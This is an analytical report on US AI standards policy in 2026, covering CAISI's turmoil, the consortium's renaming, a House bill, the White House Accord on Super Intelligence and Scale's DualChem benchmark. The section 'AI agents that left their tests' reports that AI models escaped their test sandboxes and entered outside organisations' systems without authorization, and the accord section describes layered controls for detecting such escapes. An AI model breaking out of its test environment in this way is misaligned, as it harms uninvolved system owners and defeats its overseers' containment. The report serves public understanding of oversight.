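In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 more organisations. Most have little to do with AI, but the list includes the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that coordinates on human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity. American diplomats could have used both to find support for opposing surveillance standards.

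The list did not include the ITU, ISO or IEC. The government could not have left ISO or IEC on its own, because ANSI holds the American membership in both. The United States therefore stayed in every major body that writes formal AI standards, but it left some organizations where it might have gathered votes.

The action plan did not recommend direct talks with Beijing. Under Biden, officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unlike that agreement, an SC 42 standard needs support from other countries, because the United States and China have only one vote each.

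### Absence, allies and the administration's reply

Critics call this approach contradictory because a country cannot counter a rival's influence in an organisation it has left, and will struggle to do so in one it openly scorns. ANSI's warning about weak engagement rests on the same reasoning. The Atlantic Council objected to the action plan's treatment of friendly countries as customers because allies are more likely to vote with a partner than with a supplier.

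The administration replies that it chooses where to compete. When Trump announced the January withdrawals, officials told the Associated Press that they wanted to concentrate American money on UN standard-setting bodies where the United States competes with China, and named the ITU as one. On this view, leaving a body that produces declarations frees people and funds for one that produces technical standards. Kimmitt and Kratsios would say that giving allies access to the best technology is a form of partnership. The 78 applications at least show that American companies expect to find buyers.

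The strongest evidence for the reply comes from the ITU elections in Doha, where member states re-elected the American candidate almost unanimously ten months after the withdrawals. European governments cooperated with Washington at the ITU even while they argued with it over trade. This suggests that the United States did not lose support in every UN body by showing contempt for one.

It is less convincing on allies. The UN panel vote shows that friendly governments will oppose Washington on AI when they disagree with it, even if they buy American technology. A Japanese hospital's use of an American model does not oblige Japan to vote with the United States in SC 42. The joint testing agreements are a better basis for such support because they let the other country help design the method.

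Staff shortages also weaken the claim that withdrawals free up resources. In July 2026 officials warned that the Commerce and State departments did not have enough staff for their expanding commercial diplomacy, IANS reported. The action plan made the same two departments responsible for countering China in standards bodies. If they cannot fully staff the export effort, which the president ordered and large companies support, they will find it hard to spare people for years of study group meetings at the ITU.

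## Safety testing and the renamed center in 2026

CAISI had staffing problems, starting with its leadership. Three people led the center between April and July 2026, and the third was also running the rest of NIST. That summer the White House had to respond to AI agents that entered other organisations' computers without permission, a danger its 2025 policy had left out. In September Trump signed an accord with six companies on controlling their models. The year is therefore a good test of how lasting the 2025 shift was, because public worry about safety was growing under an administration that had largely stopped using the word.

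### A director for four days

Collin Burns became the center's director in April. Four days later the White House pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration, according to a report in The Hill cited in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The center tests unreleased models from Anthropic and other companies.

If the center's director has close ties to one developer, others may reasonably doubt that it will treat their models equally. The usual remedy is to keep the director out of decisions about that company. But the reported objection seems to have been more about Anthropic's quarrel with the administration than about a conflict of interest. Many experts in testing advanced models learned to do it at the companies that build them. If ties to an out-of-favour company disqualify candidates, the center has fewer experts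 to choose from, and those experts can't be sure which company will fall out of favour next.

### The consortium loses "Safety" from its name

On May 29 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST had removed "AI safety" from the members' agreement in March 2025, so the name caught up with the contract more than a year later. NIST said the group would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of AI developed in the United States. Its work now falls to six task groups:

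| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Prepares a zero draft on checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Supports a tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identifies gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI |
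| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations (BENGAL) | Looks for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Writes templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Shares ways to measure AI's relevance to chemical and biological threats |

Much of this is safety work. NIST revived the old consortium's chemical and biological group, and the risk group's tool kit is for an existing NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI.

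BENGAL is surprising because the White House had told NIST in the action plan to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. But NIST's partner in BENGAL is IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, and the goal is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a hundred reports needs to know whether it has invented one of them. Solving that problem doesn't require an official to decide which opinions the public may read. As in the action plan, a safety problem stayed on the agenda when a security agency could use the answer. None of the groups is specifically assigned to measure discrimination in hiring or lending software, though the risk group could take it up.

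Outsiders will find it hard to tell how much the groups achieve. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not published records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said in July that the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which implies that they had mostly stopped.

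The amended agreement also limits members to one approved public statement about the consortium, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. The approved statement sensibly makes clear that NIST does not evaluate or endorse anyone's products. But a university researcher who thought a task group was choosing a bad test would apparently need NIST's permission to say so in a newspaper.

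Despite the aim of promoting American AI, NIST encourages foreign organisations to apply to the consortium. It screens every applicant but excludes no country by name. This openness makes commercial sense because the consortium's drafts may go to international committees, where foreign experts would have to agree to them.

### The House bill

Congress had given CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, but no law established the center. Lutnick had announced its name and tasks in a press statement, and a later Commerce Secretary could change them the same way. A law would make the center harder to close and let Congress decide what it must do.

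The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that OpenAI published on June 2. The company proposed to strengthen CAISI, write several state AI laws into federal law, and then prevent the states from making their own. OpenAI would benefit from having a single set of rules instead of separate ones in California, New York and Illinois, but it would also face a better-equipped examiner.

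On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security" but keeping the initials CAISI.

The proposed name fits the center's best-known work, which consisted of security and capability tests. It fits less well with Lutnick's instruction to help secure American dominance in international standards. But names have been poor evidence of substance throughout this history. In Roll Call's account, members debated money and staff and did not mention China or the international standards bodies. The vote therefore shows that both parties wanted a permanent testing center, but not that they shared Lutnick's view of its purpose.

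The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle the amount later.

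A comparison with Britain suggests that Obernolte was right about the smaller sum. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which carries an Associated Press investigation, the center's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The bill would raise the American center's budget to about a quarter of the British level, and the withdrawn amendment would have raised it above Britain's.

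The committee also approved bills that would direct NIST to support standards for tracing the origin of digital content, set up a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems, and develop voluntary resources for documenting models. This work is similar to what NIST was doing before 2025.

The bill on the center had apparently not become law by early December, since the center took a different name in the autumn and its budget was still $10 million in November. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan are also leading a larger draft that would establish the center by law, add safety provisions for advanced models, and override many state AI laws. The bill's prospects may depend on the dispute over state laws, because some members who want a stronger center may not want to override those laws to get it.

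### Fall's resignation and the missing reports

Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure on July 20 without giving a reason. The Hill reported that his appointment was meant to be temporary, so the resignation alone is weak evidence of a dispute. NIST director Arvind Raman also became acting head of the center and still held both jobs in November.

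Other signs suggested that the center had lost standing. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, it did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, although testing what AI can do with such vulnerabilities was one of the center's main skills. The center also lacked an obvious ally in the White House. David Sacks, one of the action plan's three signatories, had left as special adviser in March, and by July Trump had not replaced him.

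ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. By November, according to ABC, the center had "stopped publishing its research".

The center still publishes some of its work. It released two assessments of Chinese models in July and another in September, and a draft on measuring AI's effect on human performance is open for comment. The unpublished reports are more likely to be about American models. The AI Safety Institute had published two reports on American models in late 2024. If the center now publishes its findings on Chinese models but keeps those on American models private, readers cannot compare the two, and the published reports will look more like advocacy.

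The center may have had legitimate reasons for not publishing its results. A report on an unreleased model can contain trade secrets or show criminals where the safeguards are weak, and developers who give the center access voluntarily could refuse next time. British and American testers have handled this before by publishing results without the dangerous details. The center gave no explanation, so Congress could not tell whether confidentiality, a staff shortage or political pressure was responsible.

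### AI agents that left their tests

The incidents that AI companies disclosed that summer made the silence harder to defend. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

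To measure hacking ability, a developer typically gives a model a practice target on an isolated network, which is meant to keep the model away from real computers. If the isolation has a gap, the model may reach a computer whose owner never agreed to the test. This can happen without a criminal being involved, unlike the misuse that CAISI's published tasks emphasise.

In 2025 Lutnick had left autonomy off his list and limited the center to "demonstrable" risks. The incidents that summer made it much harder to call autonomy an undemonstrated risk. They fell far short of a permanent loss of human control, but they involved real systems belonging to outsiders.

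Public concern about AI safety was widespread six weeks before the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

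Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The two-page text says companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up four layers of control.

Suppose a company is testing an agent that tries to leave its test environment. The company's internal controls should detect and stop the attempt. A separate internal team should check that the alarm works and that engineers fix the gap. An independent auditor or evaluator should then assess whether the controls work as the company claims. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of these groups and make sure the company corrects the problems they find.

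The controls should cover a model's capabilities and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) during both training and use. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks, which were already on the center's list. It also says that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a risk the list did not include.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text of the accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

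The accord includes an independent audit, which is more than most promises of self-regulation contain, and a chief executive who has signed it publicly beside the president will find it embarrassing to ignore. But the information goes to the company's own board. The test reports required by Biden's Executive Order 14110 went to the government, which could compare one company with another. The accord gives no official the information to make that comparison. In November the administration still had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

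The accord partly reversed the 2025 shift in what the administration acknowledged as a problem. Lutnick's list had omitted unintended behaviour by the models themselves, but it was a central subject of the accord, which the president signed. The administration still preferred voluntary measures and still used the language of competition. While promoting a new government website, Trump said, "We're leading now over China and everyone else".

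### A new term for AI and a new name for CAISI

Trump also signed an executive order on September 29 telling the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to the launch of the action plan in July 2025, when Trump complained that he couldn't stand the word "artificial". He settled on the new term in a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026. A State Department official then told American diplomats to use it in all their documents and positions, which helps explain why the United States tried to rewrite the ITU's resolution two months later.

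The order applies "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and says the executive branch will not "acknowledge" the old term. But it cannot amend statutes, and the laws that give NIST its AI duties still say "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition.

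NIST complied quickly but unevenly. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30 but still links to the AI Risk Management Framework, which has kept its name. Companies that cite the framework in contracts and policies will probably be glad of that.

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, he also gave it new tasks, but this time the center's description barely changed. NIST still presents it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, now on "commercial SI systems". The new name is therefore not evidence that the center was returning to its work under Biden or moving further away from it.

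### Reporting to the White House

In a more important change, the government recently asked officials at the center to report their findings informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials quoted in a November 8 ABC News report. The report does not identify the office.

By then the White House had a new AI task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period that runs to mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and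 dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Raman, the center's acting head, is neither the chair nor a vice chair of the task force.

Critics of the reporting arrangement fear that the White House will politicise the center's work and that staff will soften or withhold findings the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to serve the public well. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be no record for Congress to request if an official changes a report after a telephone call.

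Others think direct contact with the White House could help the center, which had a small budget, an acting head with another full-time job, and no named role in Gold Eagle. It could bring the center more attention and money. The center may also have more influence over a risky release if its warnings reach the president's staff instead of stopping at the Commerce Department.

The center belongs to NIST, whose director the president chooses, so the White House could always influence it through the normal chain of command. The staff may now be losing some distance from day-to-day politics. The dismissal of Burns shows that the White House had already intervened in the center's affairs months before, which makes the critics' fear more plausible. But the accounts of two anonymous former officials are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, and nobody has shown that the White House changed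 a finding. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, and pointed to its task force and the planned risk report.

The two readings are compatible. A center that helps the White House could receive a larger budget and lose the freedom to embarrass a company the White House favors. The best evidence against the pessimistic reading would be a published evaluation that found a serious flaw in a leading American model. Such an evaluation would also make other countries more likely to adopt American tests, because it would give them reason to believe the center reports bad results for American models.

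### DualChem

On October 28, Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation systems for businesses and governments, released a product of the center's safety work, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts selected its 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with bad intentions, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Dual-use questions are harder for developers to handle because a model that refused them all would be useless to students and laboratories.

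Scale ran about 30 advanced models on the benchmark. On average, they answered about half of the 600 questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 percent correctly. A higher score has both benefits and risks, because a more accurate model is more useful to everyone who asks, including people who intend harm.

The models did worse on judgement. Their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and they still answered most of the questions they identified as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. Training models to identify risky questions better would therefore solve only part of the problem, because they also have to act on what they identify.

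Scale wants DualChem to help show how much a novice gains from using a model. Accuracy on the benchmark's questions is only indirect evidence of that, because a correct answer may be too technical for a novice to follow. A direct test would compare novices who use the model with novices who don't. Scale kept the questions private, as CAISI did with some of its own tests. The company would like to build similar benchmarks for the government in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in DualChem's reputation.

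DualChem is good evidence that the work the AI Safety Institute was set up to do has continued on chemical risks, with a private partner presenting the results. The partnership dates from February 2025, after Trump returned to office but before Lutnick renamed the institute, and it continued through both changes of name. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

### Who writes the minimum standards

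On December 3 members of the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the September accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
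| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The White House statement uses the phrase "monitor model safety", whereas Lutnick's June 2025 announcement used "safety" only in the institute's old name. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline.

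The companies appear to be writing the minimum standards themselves. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the signatories "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls". In September they had also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may write a common text, but the December commitment would allow each of the six to write its own. Neither a common text nor separate ones would be standards in the sense used by ISO or NIST, because no recognised body would have approved them and competitors, customers and foreign experts would have had no right to comment.

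An auditor needs criteria to measure a company against. If the company wrote them, a favourable audit shows only that it follows its own rules, which may be strict or lax. The signatories could borrow from ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, though neither would help an auditor determine whether an agent's test environment is secure.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but it would then be partly checking its own work.

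CAISI has no announced part in writing the standards or choosing the auditors, and for now the companies can meet all five commitments without consulting it. It would be a natural candidate for both jobs, since its tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards and it already tests the signatories' models. It could, for example, publish a minimum test of whether an agent can leave its environment, for each auditor to run.
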